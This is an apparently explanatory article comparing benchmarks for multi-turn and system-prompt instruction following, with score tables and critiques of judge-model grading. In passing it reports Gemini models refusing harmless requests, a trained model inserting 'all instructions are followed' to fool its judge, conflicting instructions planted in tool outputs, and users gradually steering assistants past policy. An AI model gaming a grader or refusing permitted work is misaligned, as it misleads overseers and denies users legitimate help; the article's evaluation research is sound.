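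The score for each turn is also an average of four numbers, which He and colleagues take from IFEval's strict and loose scores for single constraints and for all constraints together. By this average, the small Llama model drops from 80.1% to 64.1% in English. Varshney and Yadav tested the same model on the English conversations but counted a response as correct only if it met every constraint under strict scoring, and accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 40.0%. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the measure. A reader who sees only "Multi-IF, turn three" can't tell whether a model failed on a third of the conversations or on more than half.

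Part of any such fall is arithmetic. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, satisfies two together 81% of the time and four together 66% of the time, even if it forgets nothing. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that performance also declines when all the rules are in one message, a simpler setting that it treats as the basis for following rules across turns. Because Multi-IF adds a constraint with every turn, its scores alone can't show how much of the decline is due to the conversation.

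He and colleagues saw this problem and tried to measure forgetting directly with an instruction forgetting ratio, the share of constraints that a model met at one turn and broke at the next. The ratio was highest for the two Gemini 1.5 models, partly because they refused harmless requests such as writing in capitals. It was also generally higher between turns one and two than between turns two and three, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that the constraints that survive turn two are easier.

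The ratio doesn't isolate forgetting, though. If a model keeps to a word limit in a random 80% of its responses, regardless of history, the measure will count the other 20% as forgetting. To rule out random failure, one would have to give the model the same constraints in a single message and compare the results.

The opposite measure, the error correction ratio, is the share of broken constraints that the model later meets. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini had the highest ratios, at around 25%. He and colleagues attribute this to the hidden reasoning these models do before they answer, where they can catch earlier mistakes. The other models had no such step, and He and colleagues point out that a model can hardly reflect on its errors in the response itself without breaking the format rules.

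Published scores for later models are not clearly higher. Qwen's page for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct lists four models with Multi-IF scores between 67.9% and 77.5%. LLM Stats' *Multi-IF*, a third-party list of 20 models, ranks Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 first with 80.6%. If these figures are averages over three turns, only the 80.6% exceeds o1-preview's 78.9% from 2024. However, the top-ranked model on that list dates from July 2025, so the strongest current models may do considerably better.

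### EvolIF lets the conversation run until the model keeps failing

Jia and colleagues criticize Multi-IF because its conversations have a fixed length and each cover a single topic. Conversations in their benchmark, EvolIF, have no fixed length, and the simulated users move between topics and return to old ones.

A program first scripts each conversation. At every turn, it has the user continue the current topic, start a new one or return to an earlier one, then adds, changes or removes constraints on that topic. Each topic has its own constraints, so the model must go back to the right ones when the user returns. In one example, the user wants a happy song in support of a new school playground and later asks that it begin with the word "kids". The conversation then turns to a restaurant description for older readers. When the user comes back to the playground and asks for exactly 12 bullet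 points, the happy tone and the opening word still apply.

The topics are IFEval's 541 prompts with their constraints removed. Jia and colleagues sort the constraints into 12 groups, such as length, letter case and forbidden words, and allow at most one from each group at a time, which prevents contradictions like all capitals and all lowercase. Code checks nine of the groups. GPT-4.1 rates responses on the other three (emotion, style and the reader's age) from 1 to 10, and scores above 6 pass. Language models turn the script into messages in 500 personal styles. Automatic checks flagged about 1% of the messages for a missing constraint, and people corrected those where necessary.

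To decide when a conversation ends, Jia and colleagues give the simulated user a patience score *P*, which starts at 3:

*P*(*t*) = *P*(*t* − 1) − 1 if the response at turn *t* fails, and 3 otherwise.

The conversation stops when *P* reaches 0, after three failures in a row. One success restores full patience. The idea comes from flow theory in psychology, according to which people can stay absorbed in an activity through small disruptions but not through repeated failure. Jia and colleagues concede that no research shows that three is the right number.

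With this rule, researchers can measure how long a model lasts in a conversation. The table below shows an example eight-turn conversation in which the model fails turns three, six, seven and eight by breaking one of two constraints each time.

| Measure | What it computes for one conversation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance: length | Turns until the conversation ends | 8 |
| Endurance: accuracy | Sum, over all turns, of the share of constraints met | 6 |
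| Endurance: success | Turns with every constraint met | 4 |
| Endurance: longest run | Most consecutive turns with every constraint met | 2 |
| Recovery | Share of failed turns, leaving out the last turn, that a success follows | 1/3 |
| Stability | Share of turns with every constraint met | 50% |

Jia and colleagues average each measure over 150 conversations. Their 2025 preprint uses the name "robustness" for stability. They tested ten models, all released in 2025:

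| Model | Length | Successful turns | Longest run | Recovery | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 29.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 27.5% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 19.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 15.9% | 44.4% |
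| Seed 1.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 15.9% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 19.1% | 39.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 15.8% | 38.6% |

Scores differ far more than on IFEval, where strong models are now a few points apart. GPT-5 completed more than three times as many successful turns as Llama 4 Maverick. Using only 30 of the 150 conversations ranks the models in roughly the same order.

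EvolIF also seems to measure something other than the ability to process long texts. For five of the models, Jia and colleagues compared EvolIF scores with scores on LongBench Pro, which tests that ability, and found a correlation of only 0.35. DeepSeek-V3.2 came second of the five on LongBench Pro and last on EvolIF. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the view that a model can have the whole conversation in its input and still apply the wrong rules.

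### What EvolIF's numbers owe to its rules

Jia and colleagues conclude from the recovery scores that all models are bad at recovering from failures. The stopping rule explains some of the low scores. Every finished conversation ends with three failures in a row, two of which count as failures without recovery. A model that fails once, corrects itself immediately and much later fails three times in a row scores 1/3, as in the example above, while a model that never fails before the final three scores 0. The low correction ratios on Multi-IF, which has no such rule, are better evidence that models rarely correct their mistakes.

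Stability has a similar ceiling. In a conversation of *N* turns, it can't exceed (*N* − 3)/*N*, or 70% for ten turns. It also gives short, bad conversations as much weight as long, good ones. Dividing GPT-5's successful turns by all its turns gives 72.9% instead of 66.4%.

The patience setting affects the size of the gaps between models. GPT-5 leads Llama 4 Maverick on the accuracy version of endurance by 5.0 with a patience of 1, where the first failure ends the conversation, and by 11.9 with a patience of 3. A statement such as "GPT-5 lasts twice as long" therefore means little without the patience setting.

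One hard constraint can also end a conversation by itself. Models averaged 89% when they had to avoid certain words but only 36% when they had to use a keyword an exact number of times. On exact counts, GPT-5 scored 91% and Gemini 3 Pro 81%, while seven of the ten models scored below 30%. If such a rule applies for three turns, a model that can't count keywords will probably fail three times and end the conversation, however well it keeps track of everything else. Some of the gap between the leading models and the rest therefore probably reflects counting ability.

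Jia and colleagues emphasize memory, interpreting the points where conversations ended most often, around turns four to five and eleven to twelve, as limits on how many topics and rules the models can track. That may be right for the later turns. But turns four to five come just after the first turn at which a conversation can end, so many of those endings may be conversations in which the model failed from the beginning.

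EvolIF would also miss the assistant's second mistake in the billing conversation. It checks only the constraints in force, so it detects a leftover rule only if that rule conflicts with a current one. A model will fail if it still writes three bullet points after the user has asked for five, but it will pass if it keeps using bullet points after the user has dropped that requirement. A company whose customers often change their minds would need to measure relapse separately.

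In both benchmarks, the user's next message is the same whether the last response was right or wrong. A real customer who asked for short replies and got a long one might write "shorter, please", which repeats the rule and makes the next turn easier. The tests may therefore overstate how long a mistake lasts when the rule is the customer's own request. But the telephone company's customers don't know that the operator has set an 80-word limit, so they are unlikely to remind the assistant of it. A scripted user who never complains may be realistic for operator rules.

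## The case for realistic requests graded by a judge model

Some researchers care most about the constraints that EvolIF relies on a judge model to grade, such as emotion, style and the reader's age. They think a test without such constraints avoids the judge's mistakes but covers only a small part of what people ask for.

The judged tasks in ComplexIF suggest how small that part may be. Xu and colleagues gave these tasks the same mix of criteria as AdvancedIF, a benchmark with human-written criteria. Programs could decide only 2,044 of the 10,003 criteria, and the other 80% needed a judge.

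Some requirements are never stated as rules. In one example from *Hy-MultiTurn*, a Chinese-language test by Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), a user mentions that the couch is covered in cat hair and, dozens of turns later, asks for ten easy flowers for the home. A response that recommends lilies fails because lilies are toxic to cats. Ye and colleagues also labeled 1,875 real conversations that a filter had flagged as likely to have gone wrong, and found a substantive problem in 1,354. Nearly half of those matched one of the six failure types in their benchmark, such as forgetting a passing remark or using a price that the user had since changed. These failures do occur in real use, but the filtered sample doesn't establish how common they are overall.

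### Four kinds of failure in MultiChallenge

MultiChallenge, the test from Scale AI's research arm, has 273 conversations of up to ten turns. The history is fixed, and the tested model writes only the last response. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, divide the conversations into four categories:

| Category | Conversations | What the last response must do | Example |
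|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | Obey an instruction from the first message | Recommend only films suitable for a general audience |
| Inference memory | 113 | Take account of a fact the user mentioned earlier | Suggest desserts without nuts for someone with a nut allergy |
| Versioned editing | 41 | Find the right earlier version of a text and edit it | Go back to the schedule as it was before a workshop's end time changed |
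| Self-coherence | 50 | Stand by earlier responses when the user contradicts them | Point out that the user still has to register the e-reader |

In the retention example, a user organizing a children's film festival asks the model never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. After some discussion of themes, the user asks for historical films that show diverse cultures and periods. A model that responds only to the last message could easily suggest a film for adults. To catch that, a checker would need the age rating of every film a model might name.

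Retention is the category closest to an operator's standing rules, although here the rule comes from the user. The overall score is a plain average of the four categories, so models with similar overall scores can differ widely within a category. At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led OpenAI's o1-preview by four points overall, 41.4% to 37.2%, but by 24 points on retention, 58.6% to 34.3%. o1-preview led by almost 15 points on versioned editing.

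Sirdeshmukh and colleagues used language models to draft the conversations. One model planned a conversation that might provoke a particular failure, another played the user, and a third, drawn at random from six leading models, played the assistant. The planner adjusted the plan after each turn and stopped when the assistant failed. If the assistant hadn't failed by the turn limit, the researchers discarded the conversation. Annotators then edited the drafts, which took 74 minutes per conversation, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch. The final set includes only conversations that at least three of the six models failed.

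That last rule caps the models' average score at 50%, however capable they are, because at least half of them must fail each conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues emphasize that no leading model reached 50% at launch, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of the six, 41.4%. The average was about 23%, so the conversations were harder than the rule required. The kinds of request in the test are realistic, but the scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose conversations that go wrong.

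### One question for the judge

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave a judge model the whole conversation with general criteria for passing and failing. Its verdicts matched those of human raters only 37% of the time, less often than random guessing would. They suspect the judge could not reliably grade tasks that it would mostly have failed if it had attempted them.

They therefore had an annotator write one yes/no question for each conversation that a judge can answer from the last response alone. For the nut allergy, the question is whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. The annotator has already identified the allergy as relevant, so the judge no longer has to. Agreement with the human raters rose to 94%, and the judge's average score for each of the six models was within 1.6 points of the human raters' average.

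The human raters failed about 77% of responses, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them 77% of the time. The judge's 94% agreement is clearly better, but it could still make errors in the smaller categories. On retention, o1-preview scored 34.3% with human raters and 28.6% with the judge.

The method also limits what the test can contain, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations whose question was too hard for current judges. MultiChallenge therefore doesn't test operator rules that are hard to grade even with a careful yes/no question.

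### The leaderboard and its revision

Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* leaderboard listed these scores, among others, on April 24, 2026:

| Model | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 75.5% ± 4.1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% ± 1.7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 69.2% ± 3.1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.7% ± 2.2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1, thinking | 63.4% ± 2.1 | 4 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 63.2% ± 1.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 59.0% ± 0.4 | 10 |

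A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence interval lies entirely above its own. Three models therefore share first place, although their scores differ by up to six points.

Some of the intervals are surprisingly narrow. With only 273 conversations, sampling error alone would give a score near 60% a margin of about six points either way. An interval of 0.4 points probably reflects only how much the score varied when Scale reran the same conversations. It indicates whether a difference would recur on this test, but not whether it would hold for other conversations of the same kind.

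In February 2026, Scale replaced the judge, which had been GPT-4o at launch, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 tasks, a fifth of the total. Gupta and Siegel (2026) explain in *MultiChallenge Update* that they tightened the yes/no questions, removed cases in which several responses could count as correct, and reran the latest models. They report that agreement between the judge and human raters rose by more than five points. Agreement was 94% at launch, so either it is now almost perfect or it had fallen before the update, perhaps because newer models fail in less obvious ways.

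The revision probably improved the test, but it made new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Human raters graded the original tasks to produce the launch score of 41.4%, while the 75.5% comes from a new judge and partly new tasks. Grading alone is unlikely to explain a 34-point difference, so models have almost certainly improved, but it is unknown how much of the difference came from the revision. The revision could fully explain a five-point difference between a 2025 score and a 2026 score.

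Comparisons on the revised test are safer. Gupta and Siegel find the clearest progress on inference memory and instruction retention, but the best model reached only 57.5% on versioned editing. They also asked whether 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods, though three models were above it a month later.

On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% with reasoning turned off and 37.2% with reasoning at the maximum. Reasoning usually helps models follow instructions, so a technical problem in the setup, such as responses being cut off, seems more likely than a real loss of ability.

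### AdvancedIF: people write the requests and the criteria

Language models wrote the first drafts of MultiChallenge's conversations, which some researchers see as a weakness. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, some of whom had also worked on Multi-IF, had people write every prompt and every rubric. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations in three parts:

| Part | Conversations | Average turns | Average criteria |
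|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests with at least six instructions | 402 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

For the multi-turn conversations, an annotator chatted with a model and then wrote a final message with further instructions. The same annotator wrote the rubric, so the criteria should reflect what the annotator meant by the request. Like MultiChallenge, AdvancedIF contains only prompts that caused a failure during collection, so its scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use either.

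A response passes only if it meets every criterion. One rubric used to train a judge concerns hikes in the Ozarks. It requires five to eight hikes, ordered from shortest to longest, with each trail name in bold, italic and underlined, and two trails from the previous turn replaced. The example response met six of the seven criteria but put the trail names only in bold, so it would fail. A program could check several of these criteria, but a judge can grade them all together.

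He and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and obtained these scores with the models' reasoning on:

| Model | Single requests | Carried over | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.9% |

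Claude 4 Sonnet beat GPT-4.1 on the first two parts but scored more than five points lower on system prompts, the part that matters most to an operator.

The system prompt part has the most criteria per conversation, and all of them must be met, so its scores don't show that system prompts are the hardest place for a rule. If GPT-5 meets each criterion independently of the others, its scores correspond to about 98% per criterion on single requests, 95% on carried-over instructions and 97% on system prompts. By this rough estimate, GPT-5 finds instructions from earlier turns harder to follow than instructions in the system prompt.

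The best score on Mercor's *AdvancedIF* page was 86.7% in August 2026, up from GPT-5's 77.9%. If a model other than o3-mini was the judge, part of the rise may come from the grading.

AdvancedIF also provides some evidence that judged tests detect progress that IFEval misses. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with rubric-based rewards, which raised its AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1% but its IFEval score only from 89.9% to 90.0%. They used o3-mini for the final grading and a different judge during training, so the model can't have improved merely by learning the training judge's weaknesses. However, the same vendor supplied the training and test prompts, which may have made the gain larger than it would be on unfamiliar requests.

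### How often is the judge wrong?

The main objection to all these tests is that the score may depend as much on the judge as on the model being tested. When o3-mini judged a set of responses that people had graded, it reached an F1 score of 0.72 against the human verdicts. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect judge scores 1. Llama 4 Maverick, used as a judge without special training, reached only 0.52.

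Such errors add up when every criterion must pass. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent. A model that never broke a rule would then score about 82% on tasks with ten criteria. Judge errors may therefore account for some of the 27% of system-prompt tasks that GPT-5 failed, although wrong passes raise the score.

Canaverde and colleagues measured both kinds of error separately when they tested judges for SEQUOR. They had two strong models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, write responses that deliberately kept or broke one of 500 constraints. The first two columns of figures below show how all four candidate judges did. The last two show the score that a model actually obeying 90% or 94% of constraints would get from each judge at these error rates.

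| Judge | Compliant responses recognized | Violations caught | Reported score if the truth is 90% | Reported score if the truth is 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% | 76.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

Every judge's score is well below the true score. A real gain of four points still shows up as a gain of about three and a half if the tester keeps the same judge, but switching from the first judge to the last raises the score by five and a half points with no change in the model.

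The judges caught about 98% of deliberate violations, but they probably do worse on real responses, where a slip in an otherwise careful answer is likely to be less blatant. In *IF-RewardBench*, where judges ranked responses, missed violations were the main problem.

Canaverde and colleagues had also removed the constraints that are hardest to grade, dropping any, such as "Write a creative response", on which three judges agreed in fewer than 70% of cases. They left out rules about which topics a response should cover, partly because these rarely apply to many different tasks. Those choices were sensible for their benchmark, but the validation therefore provides little evidence about rules on tone and none about rules on scope. The error rates are unknown for rules like the telephone company's billing-only rule.

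### Three judges, the same responses

The error rates of a judge matter less if they affect all models equally. The comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which the choice of judge moved scores by about seven points, suggests that they mostly do. These are the figures for four of the 14 models:

| Tested model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
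| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 68.4% |

The Spearman correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.97, where 1 means the rankings are identical. All three judges scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 one to three points higher than Sonnet 4.5. But a company that graded Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus and then Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.5 would have seen the score fall from 74.1% to 68.1%, and might have rejected the better model.

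Verdicts on single criteria were much less stable than the rankings. Any two judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the criteria they graded, which sounds high, but about 90% of criteria passed under any judge, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, observed agreement was 94.5% and chance agreement about 85%, which gives a kappa of (0.945 − 0.85) ÷ 0.15, or roughly 0.63. Kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 across the three pairs, which Xu and colleagues call moderate. Even the closest pair disagreed on about one criterion in 18. These disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a single verdict isn't reliable enough for an operator who wants to know whether one response broke a rule.

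Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with other judges and more careful instructions. Their judges graded one criterion at a time, with a note on how to treat borderline cases. Kappa, in a version for three judges, rose to 0.84, but raw agreement was 94%, about the same as in ComplexIF. Much of the difference in kappa is because the models failed more criteria in Hy-MultiTurn, which makes agreement by chance less likely. The choice of judge still changed one model's score by 8.7 points, the same maximum as in ComplexIF. The rankings again hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98.

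### When even the ranking is doubtful

Stable rankings depend on judges treating all models alike, but a judge might favor models from its own developer. Xu and colleagues checked GPT-OSS 120B for this bias and found no clear sign of it. The model gave itself 2.8 points more than the other judges did, but it was just as lenient with unrelated weak models.

The scores Claude Opus gave as a judge look more suspicious. It scored the three Claude models an average of 7.6 points above the other two judges' average, and the other 11 models 4.8 points above. Its own lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.0 points when it was the judge and 1.6 points when GPT-5.5 was. Favoritism could explain this, but Claude Opus also wrote the tasks and criteria, which related models may understand in the same way. Ye and colleagues tested for favoritism across their three judges and estimated it at only 0.4 points, which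 could be chance. The effect is probably small in general, but a lead of two or three points under a judge from the same family is weak evidence that one model is better.

Training is a bigger threat to rankings. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found their model adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which led the judge to pass them wrongly. They trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against responses that break off. They report that this solved the problem. A developer who trains against a judge without such precautions could produce a model that rises in the ranking without following instructions any better, and the gain might disappear under a different judge.

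The telephone company can therefore use a test graded by a judge model to choose between two versions of its model, provided that the same judge grades both with the same questions and their scores differ by more than a few points. A score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of responses break a rule. To estimate that rate, the company would need people to grade a sample of its own conversations, including some that the judge passed, and use their verdicts to correct the judge's score. For the billing-only rule, a few hundred of these human verdicts would probably be more informative than any published leaderboard.

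## The case for testing operator rules separately

AdvancedIF scores instructions in the system prompt separately, and some researchers think anyone deploying a model should look at these scores first. The telephone company's customers didn't choose its 80-word limit, and some of them will ask for a longer explanation. The model then has to work out whose instruction takes priority. IFEval doesn't test this, because the person who asks the question in its prompts also sets the word limit.

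A model has to follow an operator rule throughout a conversation, and the rule often forbids something or applies only under certain conditions. A rule to discuss only billing, for example, matters only when a customer asks about something else. If no customer in the test does, a model that ignores the rule still passes. A useful test therefore has to create situations in which what the customer wants conflicts with the rule, and record which rules apply at each turn.

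### Five turns under one system prompt

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 system prompts, which annotators selected from thousands in online logs and rewrote. The annotators also prepared five user messages for each prompt. Under one prompt, the model must act as a calculator and start every response with "Beep-beep". Of the 2,500 user messages, 1,951 fit the system prompt and 549 contradict it.

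The annotators wrote a checklist for each message of the operator rules that apply to it, with an average of 2.4 rules per message. GPT-4o then judged the responses against the checklists, and its verdicts matched human verdicts more than 94% of the time.

The benchmark has three scores. The constraint satisfaction rate is persistence (here, the share of applicable rules that a response meets), averaged over turns, and the instruction satisfaction rate is mean per-turn accuracy. The third score measures how long a conversation stays free of breaches:

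session stability rate = number of turns before the first breach ÷ number of turns in the conversation

Qin and colleagues average each score over all conversations. Suppose two rules apply throughout a five-turn conversation, and the billing assistant breaks one, the word limit, at turn three only. Its constraint satisfaction rate is 90%, its instruction satisfaction rate is 80%, and its session stability rate is 40%, because only two turns come before the mistake. The same mistake at turn five would have given a session stability rate of 80%.

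The table shows seven of the 16 models, with the instruction satisfaction rate also split by whether the user's message fits the system prompt.

| Model | Constraint satisfaction | Instruction satisfaction | Session stability | Instruction satisfaction, message fits | Instruction satisfaction, message contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 76.4% | 54.4% | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 76.6% | 53.2% | 76.6% | 76.5% |
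| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0% | 74.1% | 51.8% | 75.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.4% | 66.2% | 42.8% | 68.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 60.3% | 36.6% | 60.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 43.2% | 20.8% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.0% | 26.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% | 18.6% |

Most models did worse when the user contradicted the operator, but often only by a few points. The comparison probably understates the effect of a conflict, because a response to a contradictory message only has to satisfy the system prompt, while a response to a compatible message has to satisfy both the system prompt and the user. That may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost six points higher on the contradictory messages.

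GPT-4o completed all five turns without a breach in about 32% of conversations. If its failures had been spread evenly and independently, the figure would have been about 26%. The failures therefore cluster somewhat, presumably because some system prompts are harder to follow than others. An average over 500 system prompts therefore poorly predicts how a model will handle any one of them.

Qin and colleagues also examined how differently models treat system prompts and user messages. A model receives both as one stretch of text, with only short markers showing where each begins. They relabeled system prompts as user messages and measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input as it computes a response. Relabeling barely changed attention. The researchers conclude that obedience to the system prompt depends mainly on training data. Attention is only indirect evidence about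 behavior, but the result helps explain why a model might obey constraints well and still not rank the operator above the user.

### When the user asks for the opposite

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison with IFEval. It uses three versions of each IFEval prompt. The reference version keeps everything in a single user message, as in IFEval. The aligned version moves the formatting rules into the system prompt and leaves only the request in the user's message. The conflict version does the same, but the user also asks for formatting that is incompatible with the operator's.

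A program scores the responses, and Zhang and colleagues average the strict and loose results. These are the single-turn scores for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3% | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 82.3% | 33.9% |
| Mistral Large | 83.6% | 81.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 35.8% |
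| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9% | 68.4% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score less than a point apart in the reference version but 35 points apart in the conflict version. This is the best evidence for separate tests, because the rules come from IFEval itself. An operator who compared the two models on ordinary constraints would have seen no reason to prefer either.

The full benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks. In one task, the operator wants the verbs extracted from whatever the user writes, and the user asks for a Spanish translation. In others, the conflicting instruction is in a tool's output, such as a web page the model has retrieved. Across all nine tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 91.9% in the reference version to 70.0% in the conflict version, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 92.3% to 14.0%. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did better because OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions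 by source. If so, developers can teach this skill, and current models may be much better at it than these 2024 models.

How serious a low conflict score is depends on what the operator wants. The benchmark marks a response down if it follows both instructions or asks the user which one to follow, although the loose score allows a short opening apology. This scoring suits a rule without exceptions. But an operator who asks for plain paragraphs might be happy for customers to get bullet points on request, in which case a model that provides them has done nothing wrong. The operator can reduce the ambiguity by stating which rules users may change. Zhang and colleagues also found that how strictly the instructions were worded easily influenced how models resolved conflicts.

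### A breach in a long conversation

The telephone company also needs the model to keep following its rules throughout a conversation. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) presents VerIFY, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University for conversations of up to 50 turns. It is meant to measure adherence to system instructions, but the researchers put the rules in user messages and tested no system prompts. VerIFY therefore shows how long a model keeps following a rule, but not whether it gives an operator's rule priority.

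The benchmark has 28 rules of ten kinds, and a program can check all of them. Some concern style, such as answering in bullet points. Others are meant to resemble security or safety rules. In one, the password is "green" and the model must never use that word. The final question may be harmless or may invite the model to break the rule, for instance by asking what color grass is on a sunny day.

The researchers wrote the conversation history in advance, so they could control whether the earlier responses obeyed the rule. For the four models they tested, this affected compliance more than whether the user stated the rule once, at every turn or not at all. The two smaller models followed a rule even when nobody had stated it, because the earlier responses did. Compliance dropped sharply when the earlier responses broke the rule.

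In another experiment, the history obeyed the rule until a single response, five turns before the end, broke it. In one condition, the user then repeated the rule whenever the model failed to follow it. The results for Gemma 2 27B depend heavily on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Reminder | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | No | 83.9% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Style | Yes | 86.2% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
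| Security and safety | No | 65.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Security and safety | Yes | 72.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Models seem to keep following the security and safety rules for longer, but most of these rules forbid certain words or letters, and many responses would avoid a forbidden word anyway. The sharp drop on style rules is also not typical of all models. Over all rules, the older Gemma 7B scored between 55% and 58% at every length without reminders.

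Reminders are useful to operators because their software can send them automatically. The telephone company's software can check each response for the word limit and the closing sentence, and repeat whichever rule the assistant has broken. A reminder adds only about 30 tokens. But no simple check can detect a breach of the billing-only rule and trigger a reminder.

Robinette and colleagues also tried a method that changes how the model distributes its attention, and reported a relative improvement of up to 79%. Gemma 2 27B's average rose from 46.4% to 83.1%, but Gemma 7B's fell from 56.7% to 41.0%.

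### Company policies and persistent users

The rules in the *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, by Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA, are closer to the billing-only rule. A school, for example, might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays, a task most models do readily. A filter for harmful content classified nearly all of the forbidden requests as safe, so a model has to follow the policy to refuse them, because its general safety training would rarely lead it to do so.

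From the 300 policies, the researchers kept 1,100 prohibitions that a reader can check from the conversation alone. They tested these prohibitions in three ways. In the first, the user makes one prohibited request. In the second, the user makes two to four permitted requests before the prohibited one. In the third, the user moves gradually from permitted to prohibited requests over up to seven turns. A judge model, GPT-4.1, rated the responses, and the table counts only clear violations.

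| Model | One request, no policy given | One request, policy given | Permitted requests first | Gradual conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

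Varshney and colleagues report failure rates below 4% on single requests and up to 84% in conversations. Five of the six models did no worse when a few permitted requests came first, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The higher rates come from users who keep steering the conversation towards what the policy forbids.

The last column also counts failures differently, giving the share of prohibitions that a model broke in at least one of five conversations. If the five attempts were independent, GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to a failure in about 6% of conversations, and Qwen3 8B's 84.4% to about 31%. Both rates are still far higher than those for single requests. Conversations with the company's ordinary customers will mostly resemble the first two settings, but a few people will try to get the assistant to do something else, and a company with a million conversations a month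 will have some of these people among its users.

The judge also adds uncertainty. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.51 on a small sample of GPT-4o's responses in the gradual conversations, compared with 0.73 between the two humans.

Qwen3 32B broke fewer rules than Llama 3.3 70B on single requests but almost twice as many in the gradual conversations. An operator who tested only single requests would have picked the worse model for persistent users.

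### Agents that can change an account

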